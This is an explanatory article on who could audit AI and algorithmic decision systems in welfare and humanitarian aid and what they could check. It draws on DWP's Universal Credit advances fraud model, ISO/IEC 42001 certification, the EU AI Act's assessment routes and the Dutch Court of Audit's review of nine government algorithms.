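# Independent audits of AI in public services and humanitarian aid: what they could check and who could run them

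## What an AI audit is and which systems are at issue

An AI audit systematically checks an AI system, or the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Governments and aid agencies use AI, and much simpler algorithms, to help decide who gets benefits, whom to investigate for fraud and who receives food or cash in a crisis. Researchers, officials and campaigners have proposed that someone other than the builders and users of these systems should check them. They disagree about who should do it, and some think certain systems should not run at all.

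### Three systems

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the benefit, runs a machine learning model over these requests. DWP's public record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, lists the input as real-time claim data and the output as the probability that a request is fraudulent. The model was trained on the outcomes of past advances. Requests with high scores go to an employee, who approves or refuses them. The employee is not told the score or that the model picked the case, and DWP mixes in control cases to guard against bias in the human decision.

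DWP puts the median delay at one day for legitimate claimants whom the employee approves. This excludes legitimate claimants whom the employee wrongly refuses. They get no advance, though they can apply again, and DWP's statistics count their cases as correct referrals.

Agencies often choose households for cash aid with a proxy means test, a formula that estimates how poor a household is from things a surveyor can see or ask about, such as the number of children, the material of the roof or whether anyone owns a phone. Some newer versions use satellite images or phone records. The formula produces an estimate of consumption, or a rank, and the agency pays the households below a cut-off. The mistake that matters most to a poor family is being left out. Auditors use the term "exclusion error" for the share of people entitled to or in need of help whom a system leaves out. An excluded family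 may go months without the money and be told only that its name is not on the list.

Biometric registration of refugees estimates identity rather than need. Staff of an aid agency or a host government take fingerprints, iris scans or a photograph. Software compares them with stored records and returns a similarity score, which a threshold turns into "match" or "no match". A registration clerk reads a match as a sign that the person has enrolled before, while at a food distribution point a match confirms that the person is on the list. A false match can make a newcomer look like a double claimant, and a false non-match, caused by worn fingertips or a dirty sensor, can leave someone without food. If the file reaches the government a refugee fled, she cannot change her fingerprints, and error rates do not measure this danger.

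### What counts as AI

A proxy means test may be a simple weighted sum, and few engineers would call it AI. It belongs with the other two because here too, a score that the household did not see and cannot check determines whether it gets food aid. Lawyers often prefer the wider term "automated decision-making", which Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* applies to algorithmic processes for making decisions, whether or not a human is involved. Crude arithmetic can also do great harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against benefit claimants, largely by averaging their annual income across fortnights.

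A narrow definition can also limit what the public learns. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked DWP how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation, what proportion the department had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic (age, disability, race and the other grounds in British equality law). The department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no rates, according to *Social Security Benefits* (UK Parliament, 2026). The advances model sends requests to an employee who checks them for fraud before payment, but DWP apparently does not regard that as a direct referral for investigation.

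### Audit, evaluation, certification and accreditation

An evaluation measures how a system performs. For example, DWP compared the requests that its advances model rated high risk with a random sample. Staff refused the high-risk requests as fraudulent 2.9 times as often, according to the department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). DWP describes the sample as low-risk and high-risk requests combined "in equal proportions". This presumably means that it sampled both groups at the same rate, because the ratio could not exceed two if half the sample were high-risk requests.

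An audit adds criteria and a conclusion. For fairness, DWP used a ratio that it calls relative likelihood:

relative likelihood = rate in one group ÷ rate in the comparator group

The ratio divides each group's rate by the rate of the largest group. The impact ratio, a similar measure common in employment audits, divides by the rate of the most selected group instead. DWP calculated the ratio for the share of scored requests that the model flagged as high risk and for the share of flagged requests that an employee then refused. It called any ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 "notable".

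| Group | Comparator | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that the referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
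| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 rests on 0.1% of the data, and DWP advises caution with it. The row for ages 55 to 65 is more informative. The model flagged these claimants almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but the flags led to refusal little more than half as often, so their rate of mistaken referral was more than 2.8 times as high, whatever the underlying rate of fraud. The model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, with about the same accuracy, so they were also more than twice as likely to face a check that found nothing. DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep the model running. It said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

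That was a first-party check, because DWP built the model, runs it and assessed it. A customer or funder carries out a second-party check. DWP recorded no outside supplier for the advances model. If it had bought the model, it could have inspected the supplier's work under a right-to-audit clause, a contract term that lets the buyer, or an auditor acting for it, examine the system. A donor government is also a second party when it checks the targeting model of an aid agency it funds.

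A third-party check comes from a body that is neither the organisation under examination nor its customer or funder. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a British public body, protects the rights that citizens of the EU and a few neighbouring states kept after Brexit. It looked into reports that the advances model disadvantaged certain nationalities. According to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), its staff visited the department, saw classified information, came away assured that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model, and took no further action.

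The IMA's inquiry was as independent as a third-party audit and had better access than most outsiders get, but it had no published criteria and no evidence that anyone else could examine. Its finding about inputs is compatible with DWP's ratio of 2.27, because a model that never receives a person's nationality can still flag foreigners more often if it relies on facts correlated with being foreign. The IMA's wider conclusion, that the citizens it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage, is harder for outsiders to test because DWP's figures do not separate those citizens from other non-UK nationals.

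Certification is a written statement by a third party that an organisation, product or person meets a standard. If a firm tested the advances model against a published fairness standard and signed a statement that it passed, that statement would be a certificate. Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. To accredit the firm, an accreditation body would look at its staff, methods and conflicts of interest, but would not need to examine the model. For some products, the EU's AI Act relies on notified bodies, which are certifiers that a member state has designated. "AI assurance" covers all of these activities and any other process that gives people well-founded confidence in claims about an AI system.

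### Why people propose outside checks

Affected people, meaning those a system helps to make decisions about, see very little of it. DWP withheld the advances model's architecture, training data and scale of use from the public, citing the law-enforcement exemption in Britain's freedom of information law. Some secrecy is justified, because a fraudster who knew the inputs could adjust a claim to suit them. But DWP has also kept evidence about fairness secret. An earlier internal analysis found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It became public only because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom of information rules, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP committed to publishing such analyses after Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised it, according to Public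 Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

Affected people also cannot switch providers. A customer who distrusts a bank's credit score can try another bank, but a benefit claimant has no alternative to Universal Credit, and a refugee camp rarely has a second source of food aid. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* raises the concern that taking part becomes a condition of receiving help, while others keep control over data and decisions.

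Appeals help less than they might. DWP says that a human makes every decision on an advance and that claimants can appeal as usual, with no separate process for the model. A claimant who appeals is therefore contesting a refusal by an employee who never knew that the model had picked the case. If the check only delayed the advance, the claimant has no refusal to contest. In aid work, people may have no way to appeal at all. McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve argue in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* that people should have a guaranteed right to know that a system is influencing decisions about them and how to challenge it, and that an audit must report when this right does not exist.

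DWP deserves credit for publishing unfavourable figures about its own system, but it also chose the measures and decided how to interpret them. It treated the result for couples as consistent, and therefore good, because both ratios were below one. Yet flags on couples were correct only 0.24 times as often as flags on single claimants. This was worse than the ratio of 0.58 for ages 55 to 65, which the department did count as a problem. Age was the only protected characteristic it measured, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. It classed nationality as unprotected, although section 9 of the Equality Act defines race to include nationality. An outside auditor might have accepted all of these choices, but would have had less incentive to do so.

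McElhinney and her co-authors make the general case for independent assurance by analogy with aircraft and medicines, where credibility depends on keeping assessors separate from the makers of the products they assess. They write that even the most capable aid agency cannot independently verify its own claims. They also designed a framework for such assurance, so they have a stake in the argument.

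### How widely governments and aid agencies use such systems

In Britain, a single AI model can affect a great many people. In July 2025 DWP described the advances model as the only machine learning model it had in live service at scale. The model scores almost a million requests a year, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes it. Peter Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told Parliament in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that over three years staff had rejected around 7,000 requests that the model flagged, directly saving less than £5 million. Together, these figures imply roughly one rejection for every 400 requests scored. Schofield added that the department's controls as a whole had indirectly prevented far more fraud, but conceded that the department has no formal random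 checks to measure exactly what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent.

DWP is also testing an AI model to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, though staff still make the decisions, IBTimes UK reported in November in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check whether people already on Universal Credit receive the right amount. A review can be distressing whatever its result. In *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a disabled woman told Disability News Service that the department had reviewed her claim repeatedly despite knowing her history of suicidal thoughts. Nothing in her account suggests that a model selected her. The department serves around 23 million people, and the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*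 (October 2026) describes AI trials in other parts of its work, including one to help keep child maintenance payments going.

The evidence on aid agencies is broad but less relevant, because most of it concerns general office tools or logistics. Tech Policy Press' *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sectors AI Governance Crisis* describes a survey in which aid workers relied heavily on commercial products such as ChatGPT, mostly on their own initiative, while only 22% belonged to organisations with formal AI policies. The International Rescue Committee's *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* counts 20 projects at that charity. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) reports that UN agencies were testing AI to reach dangerous areas and track displacement.

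None of these figures shows how many families a model has ranked or turned away. The most direct statement about such systems is in *SAFE AI Framework*, where McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues report that systems that determine eligibility and target assistance are going live, often without adequate safeguards. Annan (2026) supports AI in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why*, but makes her support conditional on evidence and oversight.

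### The positions and where they part

Some people would have accredited private firms carry out the audits, as in product certification. Others prefer state audit offices and regulators, which already have legal powers over government departments. Aid agencies often work where no such office has authority, so some propose a shared audit body for them, and the SAFE AI framework is a step towards one. Another proposal is an international agency. Journalists, researchers and campaign groups investigate without being invited, and their defenders think these investigations produce the serious findings. Some critics argue that certain systems should be rejected rather than audited, because an audit would only make them look respectable.

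These camps disagree on three questions of fact. The first is what outside auditors can establish about a system with the access they are likely to get. The second is whether auditors stay independent of the organisations that pay them, appoint them or give them access. The third is whether audits have changed what happens to the people these systems score.

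## The case for accredited private auditors

Private companies inspect lifts, certify medical devices and test drinking water in many countries, and national accreditation bodies check that they do it competently. Some officials, standards bodies and certification firms want to extend this arrangement to AI. A benefits department or an aid agency would hire a firm to audit its AI system, and an accreditation body would confirm that the firm is competent to do so.

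A private audit market can grow fast because a firm can sell an audit as soon as it has a customer and someone able to do the work. A government that wants a public inspectorate has to legislate, find a budget and recruit. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market. The sector employs an estimated 12,500 people and added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024.

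Firms can also specialise. An audit of a fraud model needs people who understand machine learning and people who know equality law and the benefits system. A local council or medium-sized charity with one model would not have enough work for such a team, but a firm with fifty clients would, and its auditors would learn to recognise errors they had seen at other clients.

Private firms also work across borders. This is useful to an aid agency that works in thirty countries, because a state audit office has no authority outside its own. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), Britain's national accreditation body, reported that it observed certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India while developing its procedure for AI. Certificates from bodies that UKAS accredits are also recognised abroad under an arrangement between accreditation bodies, according to PECB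 (2026), a company that certifies auditors and other professionals.

Accreditation is supposed to keep these firms honest. A certifier that passes everyone may please its clients for a while, but if UKAS withdraws its accreditation, its certificates lose much of their value to all of them. BSI (2025), Britain's national standards body and a large certifier, wants accreditation because so much of the market lacks it. It warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and said that AI developers themselves supply many of the assurance services sold in Britain. BSI also surveyed 8,911 working people in eight countries and found that 63% of senior leaders would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. BSI sells such validation, but the finding is plausible. British officials also concluded that the public cares as much about who does the checking as about how they do it.

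### From UKAS to the certificate

In December 2023, two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for organisations that build or use AI. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI. An organisation that wants proof that it meets the standard hires a certifier, and an accreditation body checks the certifier.

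| Who checks | Subject of the check | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKAS | A certifier, such as BSI | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | Accreditation |
| The certifier | An organisation that builds or uses AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Certificate for its management system |

The British government appoints UKAS through a memorandum of understanding, but UKAS operates independently. UKAS can grant, refuse or withdraw accreditation. According to PECB's description, it does not regulate, police or write standards. It cannot fine a benefits department or switch off a model.

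A certifier that wants accreditation has to meet a general standard and an AI supplement. The general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, applies to certifiers of every kind of management system, and UKAS cited it when announcing its first accreditation for AI. The supplement, ISO/IEC 42006, was published in July 2025 and adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems, including what their auditors must know. Accreditation bodies can use it as their criterion, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025).

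The accreditation body first reads the certifier's documents. India's accreditation board publishes its form for this, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), with the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006 marked in red. The certifier lists its documentation and completes its column of the checklist. The board's assessors fill in the rest, and the form has room for two rounds of response. Accreditation bodies also watch the certifier's staff audit a real client, which is called a witnessed assessment.

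The certifier then audits its clients. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the first audit has two stages: the auditors study how the client has designed its management system, then visit to see whether staff follow it. They return at least once a year and repeat the full audit every three years.

The spread of accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 is decent evidence that private auditing can grow quickly. The first accreditation came just under two years after the standard appeared. In September 2025, UKAS listed seven certifiers as near the end of its pilot, with 12 more behind them. BSI, which also holds accreditation from the Dutch national body, says it finished first, on 17 November (BSI, 2025). Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reports that ISOQAR had joined it by March, and LRQA has announced its own accreditation. In August 2026, UKAS also accredited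 PECB to certify individuals who audit or implement the standard.

### What the certificate covers

The certifier states that the organisation's AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001, not that any particular model is accurate or treats groups of people fairly.

If DWP applied for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the auditors would look for a policy on AI, a named person in charge, a risk assessment, monitoring records and evidence that managers acted on what they learned. DWP's fairness assessment would count in its favour as a record of this kind. But the standard sets no limit on disparities between groups, so DWP could hold a valid certificate while its advances model went on flagging older claimants more often and less accurately. An aid agency whose targeting formula leaves out a third of the poorest families could also be certified, provided that it has a sound procedure for reviewing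 the formula.

The organisation also defines the scope of its certificate. A department could get certified for how it manages its office assistants and leave out the fraud model. Anyone who relies on a certificate should therefore read the scope statement first.

A management system is still worth having. An auditor can do little with an organisation that has no list of its models and no record of why it chose a cut-off. Only 22% of the business leaders in BSI's survey reported having an established AI governance programme. If certification led more organisations to keep records, any later, deeper check would be cheaper.

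The bigger problem is how people promote the certificate. In its announcement, UKAS described ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework for "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent and aligned" with good practice. Manufacturing Chemist told readers that ISOQAR could offer independent assurance that their AI systems meet recognised governance benchmarks. A hurried procurement officer could easily take either statement as an assessment of the AI system itself.

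Some private firms do examine models. The British roadmap describes a BSI service that tests algorithms, models and datasets to verify that a system performs as intended, and that uses an ISO/IEC document on bias to standardise its measurements. Such testing comes much closer to what a refused claimant would want to know, but the accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 do not cover it. How much the testing can establish depends on the auditor's access, so some researchers grade audits by level of assurance.

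### Britain's choice

In September 2025 the UK government compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. It could certify or register individual practitioners, which it calls professionalisation. It could certify processes, so that a firm would earn a quality mark for how it conducts bias audits, for example. Or it could rely on the accreditation of firms. The comparison did not cover certifying AI products.

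It chose professionalisation for the near term. Process certification looked slow and expensive. In cybersecurity, certification under the Common Criteria scheme took six months to a year on average, and a 2021 survey found that many firms opted out because of the cost. Assurance firms also combine several processes in different ways for each client. And officials feared that certifying a process would suggest a consensus about good practice that does not yet exist, and make the process harder to change.

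Officials' doubts about accreditation matter more to the case for private auditors. Assurance firms offer such different services that officials saw no easy way to write general requirements for them, and there were few standards for accredited firms to certify against. They judged that the market was "not yet mature enough" for either accreditation or process certification to realise its full benefits. The government that has done most to promote this industry therefore declined, for now, to rely on accreditation to ensure its quality. UKAS still went ahead with ISO/IEC 42001, and officials accept in the roadmap that accredited certification of management systems may be the most feasible form of accreditation in the short run.

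One weakness of professionalisation is that the profession does not exist yet. Firms told officials that they struggled to hire people with the right skills. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, worked with the government to study what AI auditors need to know. They found that auditors must be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. They also found that firms train auditors in-house because outside courses cost too much or teach too little of practical use, and that newcomers have no clear route into the work.

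Access is the other shortage. Depending on the job, an auditor may need:

- the limits of what the system is meant to do
- its training data and outputs
- the algorithm and its parameters
- records of monitoring and repairs
- documents about how the organisation governs it

Clients often withhold information that auditors need. Some worry about exposing commercial secrets, or about creating a security problem by sharing more than the auditor needs. Others are busy or do not realise that their system poses a risk. The roadmap proposes secure computing environments, transparency standards and guidelines on what to share. It does not propose a legal right of access, so a private auditor would see only what the client agreed to show. A public body that buys its system from a supplier needs a right-to-audit clause in the contract before it can promise an auditor access.

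The growth forecasts are also uncertain. The government expects the market to reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, more than 18 times its size in 2024, while Sue Daley of the trade association techUK spoke of a sixfold increase over the next decade. Third-party firms make up only a small part of the market today, and an earlier government analysis counted about 161 UK-based assurance firms. The figure of 524 therefore overstates how many independent auditors a British benefits department could hire.

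The government mostly funds AI assurance work outside welfare benefits. Its £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund supports new methods for checking highly capable AI, a category that excludes modest fraud models. An earlier competition gave more than £500,000 to four teams working on bias audits in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education.

In 2026 the government launched the consortium that the roadmap had promised. BCS, the professional body for information technology, leads it. The other founding members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of technology on society. The consortium's initial term is one year, and its tasks are to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that auditors need. None of these was ready at the launch,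 and a register of qualified auditors would follow later. techUK runs a separate advisory group for industry. No organisation of benefit claimants or other affected people appears among the founding members, although the Turing research had found that auditors need to understand effects on society.

### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

Britain leaves AI audits to the market, while the EU's AI Act requires a check, which gives private certifiers a narrow statutory role.

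The Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, with requirements for data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Before such a system goes on the market or into use, its developer, whom the Act calls the provider, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets them. The assessment can take two forms. Under internal control, described in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the developer itself verifies its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. In the other form, a notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation.

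The route depends mainly on where a system falls in Annex III, the Act's eight-point list of high-risk uses. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, systems in points 2 to 8 go through internal control, and notified bodies may have a role only in point 1, biometrics. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in the law for that product.

| Type of system | Place in Annex III | Who assesses it |
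|---|---|---|
| Scoring of benefit claims for eligibility or fraud | Point 5(a) | The developer |
| Identification of people in migration, asylum and border control | Point 7(d) | The developer |
| Remote biometric identification | Point 1(a) | The developer may do so if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Confirmation that a person is who they claim to be | Excluded from point 1(a) | Nobody, under that point |

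Public benefits fall under point 5(a) of *Annex III*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. It covers systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Annex III exempts fraud detection from the rule on credit scoring, but not from the rule on benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud before an official takes over. The Commission counts it as high-risk because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. DWP's advances model closely matches this example, and under the Commission's reasoning it would not matter whether the model refers claims for investigation directly.

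Britain is outside the EU, but for comparison, an agency in a member state that built the same model would be its developer and would have to assess the model itself under EU law. DWP has in effect already done this with its own fairness assessment. If the agency bought the model, the supplier would assess it.

Even this does not apply to some tools in benefits offices. In its draft guidelines on point 5, the Commission treats systems that only assign cases to officials as outside point 5(a). It also exempts tools that translate applications or summarise medical reports for an official who must still review the material. The draft was still open to comment in June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, so these boundaries may have changed since.

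Biometric registration of refugees probably does not require assessment by a notified body. The Act treats identification as remote when it works without the person's active involvement, and a refugee who puts her fingers on a scanner is actively involved. If an asylum authority used the system to identify her, it would more naturally fall under point 7(d), which means self-assessment. Software that only confirms at a food distribution point that she is the person on the card is outside point 1(a). When immigration or asylum authorities use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public market surveillance authority does the assessment instead of a private notified body. The wording of point 5(a) also does not cover an aid agency that ranks households on its own account rather than for a public authority.

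Private certifiers thus have almost no compulsory role in the systems that decide who gets benefits or aid. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, lists the codes that certifiers must use to specify which types of AI they want to assess. Within Annex III, the only codes are for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, so a certifier that wanted official designation for benefits systems would have no code to apply under.

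### The postponement of 2026

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July, moved their start to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the start moved to 2 August 2028.

Lawmakers gave two main reasons. The technical standards meant to show developers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) had listed the same problems, including delays in designating assessment bodies. Member states were due to name their authorities by August 2025. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*.

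The Commission first wanted the duties to begin some months after it confirmed that standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes interest groups' positions. A computer industry association wanted fixed dates, which lawmakers eventually chose. Telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards appeared. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay, and campaign groups and citizens who answered the Commission's call for evidence disputed the need to revise the timetable. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses €68 million to €204 million, and did not carry out a separate impact assessment.

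For benefits systems, the wait may be longer. A high-risk system already in use before December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that starts using a fraud model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk rules apply. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, which is true of the start dates but leaves out the extra time for systems already in use.

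The shortage of notified bodies counts against the claim that private auditing can grow quickly on demand, though it does not explain the delay for benefits, where no notified body is needed. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May 2026 that procedures for designating its members under the Act might begin only in early 2027. It expected bottlenecks and said assessments would be harder without harmonised standards. Its members are established firms with decades of experience, but they were still waiting for governments to let them start. An official scheme of private audits can grow only as fast as public bodies designate auditors and write the rules.

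Late standards also increase the demand for outside assessment of biometric systems just when assessors have the least to assess against. If no harmonised standards or common specifications exist, the Act requires developers of these systems to use a notified body instead of assessing the systems themselves.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticises the postponement but, unlike BEUC, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In Raposo's view, lawmakers changed little of substance: "Brussels only bought (itself) more time." Readers who disagree about overregulation can still accept the point about time, because the amendment postpones the duties but someone still has to finish the standards.

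### A market older than its criteria

Firms were selling AI audits before anyone had agreed what standards an AI system should meet. British officials accept most of this objection in their roadmap. They found it unclear which standards should apply to AI systems or to the people who assure them. The quality of the certificates of competence on the market was hard to judge, and none came from an organisation with UKAS accreditation. The officials also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. An audit that uses a poor metric can be worse than no audit, because it gives a department a reason to stop looking for problems.

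Defenders of private auditing fairly reply that practice usually comes before standards. Somebody has to try out methods on real systems before a committee can standardise the good ones. In 2025 Singapore ran a pilot that paired assurance firms with organisations using generative AI, to develop shared norms from the work. Cybersecurity went through a similar stage, and Britain later set up a council to define its professional standards. Defenders see the early disorder in AI auditing as temporary, and ISO/IEC 42006 as evidence that it is ending.

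The reply works for the competence of certifiers, since two accredited firms that audit the same organisation against ISO/IEC 42001 should now reach similar conclusions. It works less well for the harder question of what result is good enough, where the comparison with laboratories fails. A laboratory that tests water for lead applies a legal limit set by somebody else and uses a method that others can repeat. An accreditation body can send it a sample with a known amount of lead and check its result. Nobody has a reference sample for fairness in a benefits system. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, is setting up a Centre for AI Measurement, and its chief executive has argued that assurance depends on scientifically robust measurement. Better measurement would help, but somebody would still have to decide how fair a benefits system must be to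 pass.

In DWP's figures for couples, the ratio for how often the model flagged them fell inside the department's band, but the ratio for how often those flags were correct fell far outside it. Without a set limit, two competent, impartial and accredited auditors could reach opposite results on this point, because the model would pass if tested only on the first ratio and fail if tested on the second. Choosing between the ratios means deciding how the state may treat its citizens, and a firm under contract to the department has no authority to decide that.

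The strongest case for private auditors therefore gives them a smaller job. A legislature or regulator would decide what to measure and what result is acceptable, and accredited firms would do the measuring. New York City partly did this when it prescribed ratios for audits of hiring software, but it set no pass mark. The AI Act could allow something similar, because the Commission may extend assessment by notified bodies to benefits systems without new legislation. It must first consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Self-assessment becomes compulsory only in December 2027, so the Commission will have little evidence on the first point until well after that.

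## The case for state audit offices and regulators

A legislature that decides how fair a benefits system must be could also have its own auditors check whether the system meets that standard. Most democracies have a state audit office, a public body independent of the executive that audits government and reports to parliament or the public. These offices started by checking accounts, and several now check algorithms too. Regulators such as data protection authorities do related work under their own laws.

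The main argument for using state audit offices and regulators is their legal power. A state audit office can usually demand documents and data by law, while a private auditor needs the client's consent. The office also chooses what to examine, so a department cannot exclude its fraud model, as it could when seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Because the office does not depend on the department for future work, it can publish an embarrassing finding and return later to check whether anyone acted on it.

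Parliament adds pressure because elected members receive the audit reports and can call in a minister or senior official to explain the findings in public. DWP agreed to publish its fairness analyses after a parliamentary committee criticised it. A firm under contract to DWP would have had little power to force that. Some regulators can do more than an audit office, which can normally only recommend changes. For example, a data protection authority in the EU can order an agency to stop processing personal data unlawfully.

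### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's state audit office, concluded in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) that ministers needed to scrutinise complex automated systems more closely. The Dutch government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors wrote one in consultation with many government organisations. They also tested it, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, which presents the framework to audit offices in other countries.

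The auditors then selected systems for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). They looked for algorithms in current use that had a large effect on citizens or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. They also wanted a mix of policy areas and of simple and complex systems. They chose nine, each from a different organisation, and assessed them against the framework. Three met all the basic requirements, as the court announced in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

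| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Decides whether a person is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks that benefit payments are regular | Passed |
| Benefits department of the tax authority | Helps award housing benefit | Failed on IT controls |
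| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Failed on IT controls |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide on pandemic support for businesses | Failed on IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Failed on several counts, including no check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether a foreigner has already registered | Failed on several counts, including unclear responsibilities after outsourcing |
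| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several counts, including no way to verify the algorithm independently |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This is a serious fault in a pensions office, where a corrupted record can cost a pensioner money. But a claimant cannot learn from it whether the algorithm leaves out people who are entitled to help. The court's summary gives no figures for exclusion errors or impact ratios. The court found that the police did not check for bias, but it did not establish whether their system was biased.

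The court could write requirements for access and contracts without much controversy. It would have had more trouble setting a limit on disparities between groups, because audit offices check how ministers carry out policy and generally avoid making it. The Dutch case therefore only partly solves the problem of missing criteria.

The auditors sent their report to both houses of parliament on 18 May 2022, together with their annual audit of the ministries. The ministries were used to such scrutiny, since the Netherlands Court of Audit audits their annual reports every year to judge how each minister has spent money, run the ministry and achieved results (Irrgang, 2021, *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit, on conference Better Algorithms*).

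The court said the junior minister for digitisation took immediate action and wanted to inform parliament of further measures before the summer recess. It called the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because it seemed to conflict with the minister's intentions, and said the responsible minister should ask both to deal with the risks.

The court also warned that switching off an algorithm is not necessarily safe. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

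Two years later, many Dutch agencies still lacked basic safeguards. In October 2024 the court counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested (DutchNews, *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk*, 2024). Agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them and had listed only 5% in the official algorithm register. In July 2024 the Dutch data protection authority had warned that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms (DutchNews, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024). These findings don't show what happened to the nine algorithms from 2022, but they suggest that one well-publicised audit did not lead the rest of the government to check its own systems.

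### New York's audits and others since 2025

New York State's elected comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audits state agencies and local governments. In April 2025 his office reported on the state's AI policy and on the four agencies responsible for the elderly, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. It concluded that the agencies were using AI with too little guidance, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025). The auditors also predicted that a forthcoming inventory of the state's AI would be incomplete, partly because training was "non-existent".

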